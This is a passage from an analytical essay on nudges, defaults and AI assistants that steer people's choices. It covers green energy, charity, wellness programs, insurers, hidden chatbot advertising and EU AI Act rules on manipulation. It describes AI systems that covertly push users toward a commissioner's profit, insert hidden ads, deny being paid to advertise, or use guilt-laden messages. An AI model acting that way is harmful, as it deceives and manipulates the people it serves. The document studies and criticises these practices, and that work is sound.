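Asking everyone to choose would avoid these mismatches, and it may not reduce enrollment in green power by much. In *Does Active Choosing Promote Green Energy Use*, Hedlin and Sunstein (2016) presented hypothetical energy programs to 1,245 people online. More people enrolled in green power when they had to choose between it and standard power than when it was the default. The difference came mainly from cases in which green power cost more. In those cases, many people opted out of the green default, but green power kept much of its appeal among those who had to choose.

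Hedlin and Sunstein attribute this to both guilt and reactance. People who had to choose felt guiltier about turning down green power, and those who felt guiltier were more likely to enroll. Participants disliked the green default more than the standard one, but only when green power cost extra.

These results are hard to reconcile with the German trial, in which hardly anyone selected green power when they had to opt in and few people deselected it when it was the default. But the German customers who had to opt in could ignore the button, whereas Hedlin and Sunstein's participants had to answer. People taking an online survey also have little reason to put off a decision, so inertia did less to keep them on the default. The German purchases are therefore better evidence of how many people keep a default, but the survey is a good reason to test a required choice on real customers.

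On Noggle's account, making people feel guilty is manipulative only if the facts don't warrant the guilt. Someone who turns down cleaner power to save €10 a year does some harm to others, so mild discomfort may be fitting. Angle's *Is guilt a good motivator for pro-social behaviour* (2015) goes further and suggests that policymakers deliberately induce some guilt. It cites an experiment in which hotel guests who felt guiltier were more likely to say they wanted to reuse their towels. Unlike a message written to induce guilt, such as the one about saving, a plain question about electricity lets people work out for themselves whether they have anything to feel guilty about.

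Pride may motivate green choices more effectively than guilt. In *The influence of anticipated pride and guilt on pro-environmental decision making*, Schneider, Zaval and colleagues (2017) asked people, just before they made a series of environmental choices, to think about how they would feel. Those who anticipated pride in acting had stronger green intentions than those who anticipated guilt.

### Meals

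A person can have the wrong electricity contract for years without knowing it, but will usually notice that a meal has no meat. Inattention is therefore less likely than awkwardness to explain why people accept a plant-based default. A guest who has to ask a waiter for meat in front of colleagues may eat the lentil stew to avoid a fuss.

How a restaurant designs the default affects whether people find it acceptable. In a survey described by SciTechDaily, Lemken, Simone Wahnschafft and Carolin Eggers showed 451 German adults five food defaults, each in two versions. People were more supportive of a menu with vegetarian dishes on the first pages, followed by meat, than of a vegetarian menu with meat dishes available on request. Their main reason for rejecting a default was that it seemed to intrude on their freedom of choice. Whether it would affect their own meals made little difference.

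A caterer could test whether a plant-based default helps people follow an ideal by asking guests some weeks before an event, among other questions, whether they want to eat less meat. If 90 percent of those who do and 50 percent of those who don't keep the plant-based lunch, the default is mostly helping people do what they said they wanted. If 85 percent of both groups keep it, their ideals have little effect on whether they do. The caterer would also need to ask what guests ate that evening, because eating more meat at dinner could undo the effect of lunch.

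### Charity defaults

People object much more strongly when the default is a donation. In *BE bites*, Hollingworth reports a poll by Sunstein in which 73 percent of Americans disapproved of a default that would donate $50 of a person's tax return to the Red Cross unless the person opted out. In the same poll, 80 percent approved of automatic enrollment in retirement plans. Hollingworth's explanation is that people don't want to lose money by failing to opt out.

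The cost to inattentive people can't be the whole explanation, because a green electricity default also costs them money every year, yet NFP Energie says that Swiss people rarely object to green defaults. One difference is that an electricity company has to supply some kind of power to customers who don't choose, whereas a tax office doesn't have to donate anything. A household's electricity use also contributes to the harm that green power reduces, but a taxpayer who keeps her $50 has not caused the disasters the Red Cross responds to. Preventing harm is therefore a much weaker defense of the donation default, which the majority opposes.

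The remaining justification is that many people say they should give more. But someone who wants to be more generous presumably wants to do the giving herself, and a default can take her money without her thinking about it. Lemken cites research in which people saw donors as less intrinsically motivated if a default had influenced the donation. Another study found that people see organ donation as more altruistic in countries where donors have to opt in. The default works if she wants to help the Red Cross, but it does much less to make her a generous person. By contrast, the AI that persuaded people to donate part of a £1 bonus gave them reasons.

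A charity can steer people more mildly by suggesting an amount to give. Lemken describes an experiment in which tourists on an Indonesian island were asked to contribute to conservation there. Some saw a blank space for the amount. Others saw a typical donation of 10,000 rupiah and a question about whether they agreed, or did not agree, to give it. Suggesting an amount seemed to matter more than the phrasing of the question. Unlike the tax-return default, every version asked the tourist to decide.

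### Whether a nudge displaces a tax

Even a green default that suits everyone could do harm if it makes people think the problem is nearly solved. In a 2017 blog post answering this kind of worry, Thaler pointed out that the only reference given for it was an opinion piece co-written by the economist George Loewenstein. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein explain in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this lack of evidence led them to test the idea.

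In six experiments, researchers asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax, in most cases $40 a ton. Some could choose only the tax, while others could also choose a nudge that made renewable power the default, alone or with the tax. In later experiments, the researchers varied which policy people considered first. The table shows support for the carbon tax in four of the comparisons.

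| Participants | Tax alone or first | Nudge also available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70 percent | 55 percent |
| People online who read that the tax would be painful | 45 percent | 26 percent |
| People online, by which policy came first | 61 percent | 43 percent |
| Alumni of a public policy school, by which policy came first | 76 percent | 59 percent |

The effect was smaller in some comparisons. In one, support fell from 72 to 63 percent, which was not a statistically reliable difference. A nudge toward retirement saving did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to approve two policies. The last row is the most worrying because more than half of the alumni had held positions in which they influenced public policy.

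The final experiment suggests a remedy. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. Support was 72 percent when the researchers also told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 73 percent when the researchers told them that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither statement reduced support for the nudge.

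Raimi (2022), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, accepts that promoting small green behaviors can weaken support for climate policy, but argues that this is avoidable and gives guidelines for avoiding it. The experiments support her, since one honest sentence about the size of the nudge's effect was enough to prevent the loss of support. They also measured what people said just after reading about hypothetical policies, so they can't show that customers who have lived with a green default for years become less willing to vote for a carbon tax.

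People might stop making an effort for the climate once they pay a carbon price, because they feel they have already paid for their emissions. In 2024, Eßer tested this in *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing* with 2,600 people in Germany, using real incentives. On average, drawing attention to the carbon price in the cost of fuel strengthened people's own motivation to protect the climate.

### Assistants that choose the greener option

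An AI assistant that shops, books travel or manages a home's energy could apply a green default to hundreds of decisions a year. Trials of simpler systems give some idea of how people would respond. ScienceNordic describes Danish studies in which a researcher named Toft asked households, in one study those that already had heat pumps, to let a smart grid adjust when their appliances draw power. Acceptance fell to as low as 50 percent when people had to opt in. For shopping, the closest evidence is the German food survey, in which people supported a pre-filled "climate-friendly" online grocery cart more if the shop first asked whether they wanted it. NFP Energie suggests that travel apps could list a green option first.

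None of these systems bought things for a person in every part of her life, as an AI assistant might. Across that many purchases, small surcharges add up. Suppose the woman who wants to save spends $600 a month on groceries, and the greener versions cost 3 percent more. She would pay an extra $216 a year, slightly more than one of her monthly transfers. She may care about both the climate and her savings, but only she can say how much of one she would give up for the other.

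The assistant can also easily ask her, which may be harder for an electricity company with 200,000 customers. When she sets it up, it could ask whether she wants greener options, how much more she would pay for them, and whether her answers differ for food, travel and heating. This adds a spending limit to the required choice that Hedlin and Sunstein tested. If she says nothing, the assistant should rank options by what she asked for and show their emissions alongside. The developer might believe that the harm to others justifies a green default, but no majority has authorized the developer to make that decision, and a tax or a rule would apply to everybody.

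When an assistant favors a greener option, the user needs to know that it did so, why, and what she gives up by choosing it. "I put the train first because you asked to fly less. It costs $40 more and takes two hours longer than the cheapest flight" is enough, if the flight is still on the list. If the company that makes the assistant chose the ranking, the assistant has to say that instead. AI agents that make choices on screen are susceptible to defaults, so the assistant should also tell her when it has accepted an option that a seller preselected.

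It should also be honest about the benefit. A message congratulating her on saving the planet with oat milk would give her the false sense of progress that seems to have reduced support for the carbon tax. An estimate of the emissions she avoids each year, shown next to her household's total, would be more accurate.

To learn whether people want such an assistant, a developer could randomly give users a green default, a question at setup or neither, and record what they buy. Six months later it would show all of them what the greener options had cost or would have cost, and ask which setting they'd like from then on. If many of the people with the default turn it off, it had been keeping them in a setting they didn't want. The developer should look separately at users with low incomes, since in the Swiss city they were the most likely to be paying for green power they didn't want. Someone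 who has told her assistant that money is tight until June shouldn't have to find the setting herself to stop paying extra.

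## When an employer, insurer or government orders the steering

An employer, insurer or government agency may give the woman, for free, the assistant that helps her save money or picks her train. The goal is still hers, but the commissioner, the party that orders and pays for the steering, decides what counts as success and can often see her data.

Steering ordered by an employer, insurer or government can work well for the person being steered. The savings program Save More Tomorrow was offered through an employer, and most of the employees who joined it stayed. But if a person doesn't know whose purposes the steering serves, she has consented to less than it seems. The organization's purposes can differ from hers even when both describe the goal in the same words.

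### Four questions about a commissioner

She can find out most of what she needs to know by asking four questions:

1. Does the commissioner gain when she reaches her goal, or from something beside it? A bank that holds her savings gains when she saves, but it also earns money from overdrafts.
2. Can she refuse without a penalty? If people who accept get a discount, people who refuse pay more, so a lost discount counts.
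3. Who sees the data? A record of poor sleep is of little interest to an app developer and of great interest to her manager.
4. Who may change the goal? The commissioner may be able to raise her target without asking her.

Even a small weight on the commissioner's gains can change the advice. The rule described earlier chooses the action with the highest chance of success minus a penalty. A commissioner can add a term μg(a), where g(a) is its expected earnings in dollars from action a and μ (mu) sets how much each dollar counts. The table uses invented figures for a bank's savings assistant and leaves out the penalties for simplicity.

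| Suggestion | Chance that she saves | Bank's expected gain | Score with μ = 0 | Score with μ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to this bank's savings account | 0.40 | $4 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| Transfer to a better account at another bank | 0.42 | $0 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Transfer to this bank, plus an overdraft for months when she runs short | 0.41 | $12 | 0.410 | 0.422 |

With μ at 0.001, a dollar for the bank counts as much as a tenth of a percentage point in her chance of saving, which is enough to make the assistant recommend the overdraft. The bank could still truthfully say that its assistant helps people save, since 41 percent of them would save in a given month. Detecting the one-point drop would take about 38,000 monthly observations of each suggestion, so results alone are unlikely to reveal the problem.

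### Wellness programs at work

Workplace wellness programs cover more than 50 million American workers. They typically include a health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and activities such as exercise classes. Many programs pay employees to take part, and many employers expect lower medical bills and fewer absences. If that happened, employers would benefit from the same health improvements that employees want.

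*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) reports a large randomized trial at a warehouse retail company, where 20 worksites got a program run by dietitians and 140 did not. After 18 months, 69.8 percent of employees surveyed at sites with the program said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9 percent at the other sites, and more said they were managing their weight. But the trial detected no difference in body mass index, blood pressure, medical spending or absences. Employees may have reported what the program had taught them to value, or the changes may have been too small or too recent to affect their health. On average, they had completed only 1.3 of the program's eight modules.

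Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, recruited 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois and randomly gave 3,300 of them access to a two-year program, with paid time off and rewards of up to $650. In the first year, the program had no detectable effect on 40 of 42 outcomes, including every measure of medical spending, productivity and health behavior. It did lead more employees to get a health screening and more to say that management made their health a priority, but the second effect disappeared after the first year.

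In the year before the Illinois program began, participants' medical spending averaged $1,384 less than that of employees who didn't participate. When Jones and colleagues simply compared the two groups, they found apparent savings like those in earlier studies, but the randomized comparison ruled these out. Much of the older evidence for wellness programs may therefore reflect healthier people signing up.

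An employer could profit from that without improving anyone's health. Jones and colleagues calculate that the program would have paid for itself if it had raised the share of low-spending workers at the university by 4.3 percentage points. They found no effect on which employees were still there after 30 months, so the university did not gain in this way. Because everyone in the trial already worked there, it couldn't show whether such programs attract healthier applicants.

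Refusing to take part can also be expensive. American law lets employers offer wellness incentives of up to 30 percent of the cost of health coverage, or 50 percent for programs to quit smoking. The average family plan cost $18,764 in 2017, so many employers could offer rewards or penalties of more than $5,000, though only 4 percent of large firms offered more than $1,000. Suppose half the staff earn a $1,000 discount and the employer recovers the money by raising everyone's premiums by $500. Each participant then gains $500, paid for by a colleague who stayed out. In Illinois, employees who stayed out were more likely to be among the lowest-paid quarter, and they had higher medical bills.

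Defenders of wellness programs argue that better designs would do more. The Los Angeles Times (2019) quoted the head of a wellness company as saying that incentives under $400 mostly reward people for things they were going to do anyway. An editorial published with Song and Baicker's trial suggested focusing on employees at higher risk. Both ideas are reasonable, but employees lose more money by refusing when incentives are larger, and an employer can't focus on high-risk employees unless it, or a company working for it, learns who they are.

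An AI coach would learn much more than a yearly screening does. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, poor sleep and money troubles after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot could appeal to her debts or to her exhaustion, and Lachman asks, "Who is it working for in that moment?" The nurse told the chatbot about her sleep to feel better. If the hospital can use what she said to fill shifts, it has changed the purpose of her disclosure without asking her.

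### Earnings targets in ride-hailing apps

Ride-hailing companies have used earnings goals more directly. In 2017 The New York Times reported that when Uber drivers tried to log off, the app often showed them how little more they needed to reach some sum for the day. One driver was $10 short of $330. Many drivers do work toward a daily figure, and a driver who wants $200 may be glad to know that she has made $190. But the sums in the messages often seemed arbitrary, so Uber was using drivers' liking for targets to steer them toward sums they may not have chosen.

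Uber takes a share of each fare, so it gains while a driver works toward her $200 target and keeps gaining if she drives past it. It also benefits from having more drivers on the road, because riders wait less, even if each driver gets fewer trips. An app that served her target would tell her when she had reached it and could go home. It would also subtract fuel and other costs, since a driver who takes in $200 and spends $50 on the car has made $150.

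Drivers can freely ignore such a message, which makes it a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. But the company sees every trip and every attempt to stop, and it can learn from this which messages keep a particular driver working. The driver knows much less. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 95 platform workers in 13 US states and surveyed 127 in Texas, and concluded that companies design their apps to keep people working long hours for low pay. Changing rates made it hard for workers to plan their schedules, and they couldn't fully understand how the apps calculated their pay. The interviews and survey can't show how common each practice is, but a driver who can't predict her earnings can't reliably judge whether another hour of work will get her to her target.

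### Insurers that reward activity

Discovery, a South African insurance group, runs a program called Vitality that rewards customers for physical activity. Some members can get an Apple Watch and pay for it in monthly installments, which shrink as their recorded activity rises and can fall to zero. Vitality's *Nudging you forward* openly says that the offer relies on loss aversion, because members will see an installment as a surcharge and exercise to avoid it.

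RAND's *Assessing the role of incentives in promoting physical activity* explains that Discovery commissioned the research organization RAND Europe to evaluate the offer. The study covered 422,643 members. Muoio reports in *RAND* that those who took the watch were active on 4.8 more days a month, a gain of about 34 percent, which implies an increase from roughly 14 active days to 19. Pung and Hafner of RAND Europe write that the gain lasted for the full 24 months of payments. They suggest that offering a new watch every two years might help people stay active, but this leaves open how much people would exercise if the payments ended.

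Active Black Country's *Incentives and physical activity (Vitality)* notes that members in this study chose whether to take the watch. People who were already planning to exercise more had the best reason to accept. Vitality says the study adjusted for differences such as members' health and their tendency to be active. Such adjustments may well remove part of the bias, but in the Illinois trial the comparison between participants and others remained misleading even after extensive adjustment. The watch probably gets some people to exercise more, since it puts their own money at stake every month, but the true gain could be much smaller than 34 percent.

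An insurer can gain from such a program by making its customers healthier or by attracting people who are already fit. Suppose, with invented figures, that every customer pays $3,500 a year, that a fit customer costs $2,000 in claims and an unfit one $5,000, and that the program costs $300 a member. If the program gets an unfit customer walking and cuts her claims by 10 percent, the insurer gains $200. If the free watch attracts a fit customer who would otherwise have chosen another insurer, the insurer gains $1,200. It would then earn more by advertising to runners than by coaching people who find exercise hard, even though the second group benefits more from the help.

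*The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit*, a follow-up study by Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues (2023), cites figures showing that 61 to 66 percent of British adults already meet the official guideline for weekly activity. A reward for meeting it therefore goes largely to people who needed no steering.

Vitality handles refusal fairly well, because members could decline the watch and remain in the ordinary rewards program. However, a member who accepts takes on a two-year commitment, and a month with a broken ankle could cost her money unless the insurer makes an exception. She should also ask whether her activity records can affect the price or terms of her insurance later, since she collects them to earn a discount but the insurer has other uses for them.

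The program also sets the targets, and Vitality (2023) says that it personalizes members' activity goals. A personal goal is easier for a beginner than a fixed 10,000 steps, but if the goal rises as she gets fitter, a week that used to earn the full discount may no longer be enough. She may welcome the challenge, but if she only wanted to walk three times a week, she would pay more for missing a goal the insurer chose.

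### Governments as coaches

Governments pay for steering too. Jones and colleagues report that 18 American states had built wellness incentives into Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. An AI coach could extend these programs by reminding a patient to take her medicine, or by helping someone who has lost her job find work and keep her benefits in the meantime.

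*AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* (2025) considers whether AI would improve such nudges. AI could help identify what each person wants and tailor the technique to them, which would make official steering more respectful of people's own goals. But the paper argues that governments can't simply copy the private sector's successes. It predicts that AI nudging will be less effective in public policy than in business, with more serious consequences when it goes wrong.

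An online shop learns within minutes whether a customer bought a pair of shoes, and it can try again with thousands more customers that day. A benefits office may wait months to learn whether someone found a job, and it can't easily tell whether its AI coach helped. If the shop recommends the wrong shoes, the customer can return them. If the coach wrongly persuades a claimant that she isn't eligible, she may miss a deadline and then be unable to pay her rent. Unlike the shop's customer, she also can't switch to another provider.

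The steering would also be harder to explain. *Algorithmic Nudging* (2023) warns that when an organization leaves the design of nudges to a "black box" AI system, it loses sight of the mental processes that make them work. A shop may not care why a message sells shoes, but an official who has to justify a decision to a claimant or a court needs to say more than that the message worked on similar people.

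Suppose a state judges its AI benefits coach by how many people leave the benefit rolls. A claimant wants a job, but the state saves the same money whether she finds one or gives up on the paperwork, and discouraging her may be much easier than finding her work. A system that learns from this score would drift toward discouraging claimants, even if no official asked for that. Counting people who are still employed six months after leaving the rolls would bring the score closer to her goal.

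A benefit claimant's power to refuse depends on what the state does if she refuses. A reminder service she can turn off is fairly harmless, but if skipping a session with the coach can reduce her payments, she is being ordered to attend. Privacy also matters more here, because the agency that learns of her depression may also decide whether she is fit for work. But a government answers to voters and courts in ways that an insurer does not, and many people miss out on benefits because nobody told them how to claim. A coach that tells a claimant about money the state owes her serves her goal at the expense of the government that commissioned it. Developers should test whether a coach does this, because advice that costs the government nothing reveals little about whether the coach puts her goal first.

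### Chatbots with a hidden commissioner

An employee usually knows that her employer pays for the wellness program, but the four questions are no use to someone who doesn't know that a third party ordered the steering. *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018) foresaw digital concierges that kept recommending Uber over Lyft because Uber had paid. According to Inside Retail, Microsoft began selling advertising around chatbots in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have since experimented with it. OpenAI says that advertising will not alter ChatGPT's replies.

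Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that could work advertising into its replies. They told 179 Americans that the study was about a chatbot's personality, and had them use it for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. One version had no advertising. Another mentioned products in its answers, choosing them to suit the topic and a profile it built from the conversation. A third did the same but put a "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an advertisement, which users could click to see why they were shown the product.

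About half the people shown the advertising label didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. Most people in the groups with advertising noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One said that LinkedIn Learning had come up and that it was a brand to trust. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, people rated the version with unlabeled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Each group had only about 30 people, so this ranking could change in a larger study. The finding that many people overlooked the label is better established, though more people might notice a more prominent one.

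When the researchers then asked directly about advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive. Similarly, in research on disclosed defaults, people thought worse of a designer if they learned of the steering only afterward. Participants who suspected something tended to ask the chatbot instead of clicking the link. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. An assistant's honest answers to "Are you being paid to say this?" may therefore matter more than any label.

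One person asked for help with a cover letter for a teaching job, and the chatbot added a passage in which she praised the design service Canva for her classroom materials. This went further than a sponsored recommendation, because the applicant would have sent the advertisement to an employer under her own name.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes the general problem, in which people trust an AI agent that seems supportive while it pursues goals that don't match theirs. The resulting harms it lists include political propaganda, surveillance, covert advertising and nudging. Schneier's *AI and Trust* similarly predicts that people will mistake AI services for friends and that companies will take advantage of the confusion. A human friend can also have mixed motives, but she advises only a few people and can't sell her influence over all of them at once.

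The chatbot experiment measured people's opinions but not their purchases. It also placed a product in every reply where one was remotely relevant, so its results may overstate how annoying rarer advertisements would be and understate how hard they would be to spot. Even so, it weakens the common defense that satisfied users have no complaint about hidden steering, because these users were satisfied until they understood what had happened.

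### What shared interests can pay for

The case for letting an employer, insurer or government commission an assistant is that it can fund help that people want but wouldn't buy alone. Suppose a year of coaching costs $150, is worth $100 to an employee, and saves her employer $80 in sick days. Neither would pay the full price, but if she pays $80 and the employer pays $70, both come out ahead. People who put off buying help, just as they put off saving, gain even more when somebody else arranges it. If only users were allowed to pay, people who couldn't afford an assistant would go without one.

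This argument is sound, but it depends on the $80. The two wellness trials suggest that the employer's saving may often be close to zero, so an employer that keeps paying has some other reason, which may be innocent. Jones and colleagues point out that employers may offer wellness benefits because employees value them, which can help recruit and keep staff. An employer that pays for a coach as a perk has little reason to care whether anyone walks more, or to distort the advice. When the commissioner's interests overlap almost completely with the user's, the danger is greater in one respect, because the commissioner cares enough to interfere and the user is less wary.

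The woman's goal and the bank's can also stop overlapping. The bank benefits while she saves, but in June she wants to withdraw the money for a deposit on a flat. If the assistant helped with every transfer in but becomes slow or discouraging about the withdrawal, the bank was supporting her goal only while it matched the bank's own.

### Duties of loyalty

Some legal scholars would require companies to put their users first, much as a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must act in the interest of someone who depends on her. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) examines such a duty for companies that hold people's data. It says lawmakers must decide what values the duty serves and how demanding to make it. A full fiduciary duty would protect people most, but it could make collecting and using their data very costly. A lighter duty would cost companies less and could still be substantial.

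The legal scholar David Pozen is skeptical of making companies "information fiduciaries". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he points out that supporters have presented the idea as compatible with the big technology companies' existing business models. He agrees that companies should stop betraying people's trust, but thinks that this would leave market dominance and pervasive surveillance untouched. His criticism is weaker for an assistant than for a social network, because an employer or insurer can pay for an assistant without interfering with it, whereas a social network can't easily be loyal to users while selling their attention.

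The American Bar Association's model rules allow someone else to pay a client's lawyer only if the client gives informed consent, the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the client's information stays protected. The same conditions would suit an AI assistant commissioned by a third party. The woman's employer could pay for her savings coach and learn how many employees use it, but not who they are or what they said. The employer would have no say over her target or what the coach recommends, and she could keep the coach, or at least her records, if she left the company.

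A duty like this is of little use if nobody can tell when a company breaks it. An auditor could give the assistant the same requests with and without the commissioner's instructions and scoring, then compare the advice. In the invented bank example, comparing savers' results would take tens of thousands of observations, but a few paired conversations would show the assistant switching from the other bank's account to the overdraft. The auditor should concentrate on requests where the commissioner's interests conflict with the user's, such as a driver asking whether to stop for the night or a saver asking how to close her account.

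## Where law and AI developers' own rules draw the line

An auditor can show that an assistant steers people, but needs a rule to say which steering is unacceptable. The most detailed legal rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright. Its first two bans cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, these bans came into force in February 2025, with penalties from that August. AI developers also write rules for their own models. Some of these are stricter than the law about methods of steering people, but each company is largely responsible for enforcing its own rules.

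### What the AI Act bans

The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. They are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the guidelines divide the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which must hold:

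1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques materially distort people's behavior, or aim to. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

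The guidelines also look for a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm.

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, like an image that flashes by too fast to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. The Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive ones added. The ban also covers systems that manipulate people without the company intending it, unless the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. These rules matter for an adaptive assistant because its designer may never have read the message it sent.

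Material distortion means more than a minor influence or what the guidelines call lawful persuasion. A system may lawfully appeal to people's emotions if it is open about what it is doing and its information is accurate. The law firm Wiggin lists the user's consent among the factors that separate persuasion from manipulation. EU consumer law judges distortion by whether a practice is likely to sway an average consumer, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that this may be a poor test for a message tailored to one person.

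Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are.

### The savings messages under Article 5

The table applies the conditions to three things an assistant might do to the woman who wants to save. No court has ruled on such a case, so the answers are inferences from the guidelines.

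| Condition | Automatic transfer with a notice | Guilt-laden message to make her save | Guilt-laden message to make her take an expensive loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | Arguable, since it relies on inertia | Yes, since it relies on her tiredness | Yes |
| Material distortion | Arguable | Probable | Probable |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Banned | No | Probably not | Probably |

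In the invented figures used earlier, the guilt-laden message raises her chance of saving from 30 to 47 percent, so in about one month in six she saves only because of the message. That looks like a decision she would not otherwise have made. The assistant's maker could answer that she made her informed decision in January and the message helps her keep to it. This dispute rarely needs settling, because she ends up with $200 in her own account, which she can move back the next day. The same message on the same evening would probably be illegal if it pushed her into a loan she couldn't afford.

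Most philosophical accounts of manipulation judge an influence by how it works, but under the AI Act its effects matter too. The guidelines give an example of a lawful system that uses subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices, such as quitting smoking. It falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm, whether or not the smoker asked for it. EU media law is stricter about advertising and prohibits outright any commercial communications that use subliminal techniques, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

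Some manipulation toward a person's own goal would still be illegal. If a woman with an eating disorder tells an assistant she wants to lose weight, and it shames her whenever she eats, the harm could be severe even though the goal is hers. Years of guilt-inducing messages about money might also damage someone's mental health, and the guidelines count cumulative effects. A system that checks only whether the money moved would not detect that damage.

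Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only if the system materially distorts people's behavior and is likely to cause significant harm. One example in the guidelines is an algorithm that targets people in low-income areas with ads for predatory financial products. Tiredness is not a listed vulnerability, so this ban would protect the woman only if the assistant exploited something like her poverty.

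There is a good case for requiring harm, which is usually easier to prove than manipulation. A ban on every manipulative message would depend on a judgment that experts often disagree about, as Google DeepMind found when it asked people to label difficult replies. But requiring harm means that a regulator has to wait until harm has happened or is foreseeable, and the law may not cover steering that does each person only a little harm. Akbulut and colleagues count harms below the legal threshold in their experiments, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They also measure manipulative behavior itself, because testers can observe what a model says before its release but not what will happen to its users.

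### A chatbot for stroke patients

The law is more demanding when the person is a patient. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examines a chatbot that would answer questions from people recovering from a stroke, monitor their recovery, and encourage them to take their medicine and do their exercises. The researchers, who work in human–computer interaction and law, set out ten design decisions, and four legal scholars reviewed the analysis in three rounds. The table paraphrases their examples of acceptable nudges and of manipulation.

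| Principle | Acceptable nudge | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Asks whether he wants to do his hand exercises now or later | Says his recovery will fail unless he starts now |
| Transparency | Explains that the exercises are part of his rehabilitation plan | Tells him to exercise without saying why |
| Truthfulness | Says that today's questionnaire helps track his progress | Invents a figure for how many patients never skip |
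| Proportionality | Says that his medication supports recovery | Promises that it will prevent another stroke |
| Vulnerability | Offers a shorter session if he is tired | Says he is failing his family if he skips |
| His own goals | Reminds him that he set a goal of walking daily | Tells him he should be walking 10,000 steps |

The row on vulnerability contrasts with the savings assistant. Both systems take into account that the person may be tired, but the acceptable nudge asks less of him because of it, while the guilt-laden message uses it to put more pressure on him.

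Marsfeldt and colleagues label the manipulations as leading to exclusion under the AI Act, which overstates the law. Telling a patient to exercise without giving a reason is bossy, but it is unlikely to cause the significant harm that the Act requires, as their own text mentions. Their table works better as a standard for designers. Guilt-tripping a stroke patient is a more serious legal risk, because a stroke can leave people disabled and raises their risk of suicide. A message that only annoys a healthy saver could therefore be illegal if a chatbot sent it to a stroke patient.

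They also find that medical device law can restrict a chatbot whether or not it manipulates anyone. General advice to take a daily walk usually counts as wellness advice. The same advice, offered to stroke survivors to help them recover movement, may make the chatbot a medical device. This is more likely if the chatbot tailors advice to a patient's condition or predicts what the patient will need next. If software that informs treatment decisions is a medical device, it generally needs clinical evidence and an independent review before anyone can sell it. As of September 2024, none of 1,055 customized health chatbots had approval as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia, although 59 percent presented themselves as medical experts.

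A chatbot that nudges a patient to follow his doctor's prescription carries fairly little legal risk, but one that nudges him toward a particular brand may break EU rules on promoting prescription drugs or on hidden commercial influence. Marsfeldt and colleagues warn that regulators may interpret the rules differently and that any real product needs its own legal review.

### Laws on data and design

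Two other EU laws restrict manipulation even when it doesn't cause significant harm, but each covers only part of the savings case. One is the Digital Services Act, whose Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. It applies to a social media feed, but probably not to a savings assistant that a bank runs for its own customers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process personal data fairly, which rules out unexpected or misleading uses. Searching the woman's calendar for evenings when she is tired is probably such a use. The GDPR may therefore be a better basis for her complaint than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, although the complaint would then be more about the use of her calendar than about the guilt.

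The EU may soon fill some of the gap. On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to consider. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would cover every business with an online interface, not just platforms.

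The proposal also lists designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives three examples: false claims that a product is running out, shaming consumers for not making choices that benefit the business, and defaults that consumers have to opt out of, such as pre-ticked boxes.

The item on shaming closely fits a bank's guilt-laden messages, since the bank gains from her deposits. It fits less well if she pays for her own assistant and its maker earns nothing when she saves, though the general ban might still apply. The item on defaults is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it could forbid the preselected green power that most German households kept in the trial described earlier, and perhaps a savings transfer that starts unless she objects. A transfer she asked for would not be a default she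 has to reject, so designers would have a reason to ask first.

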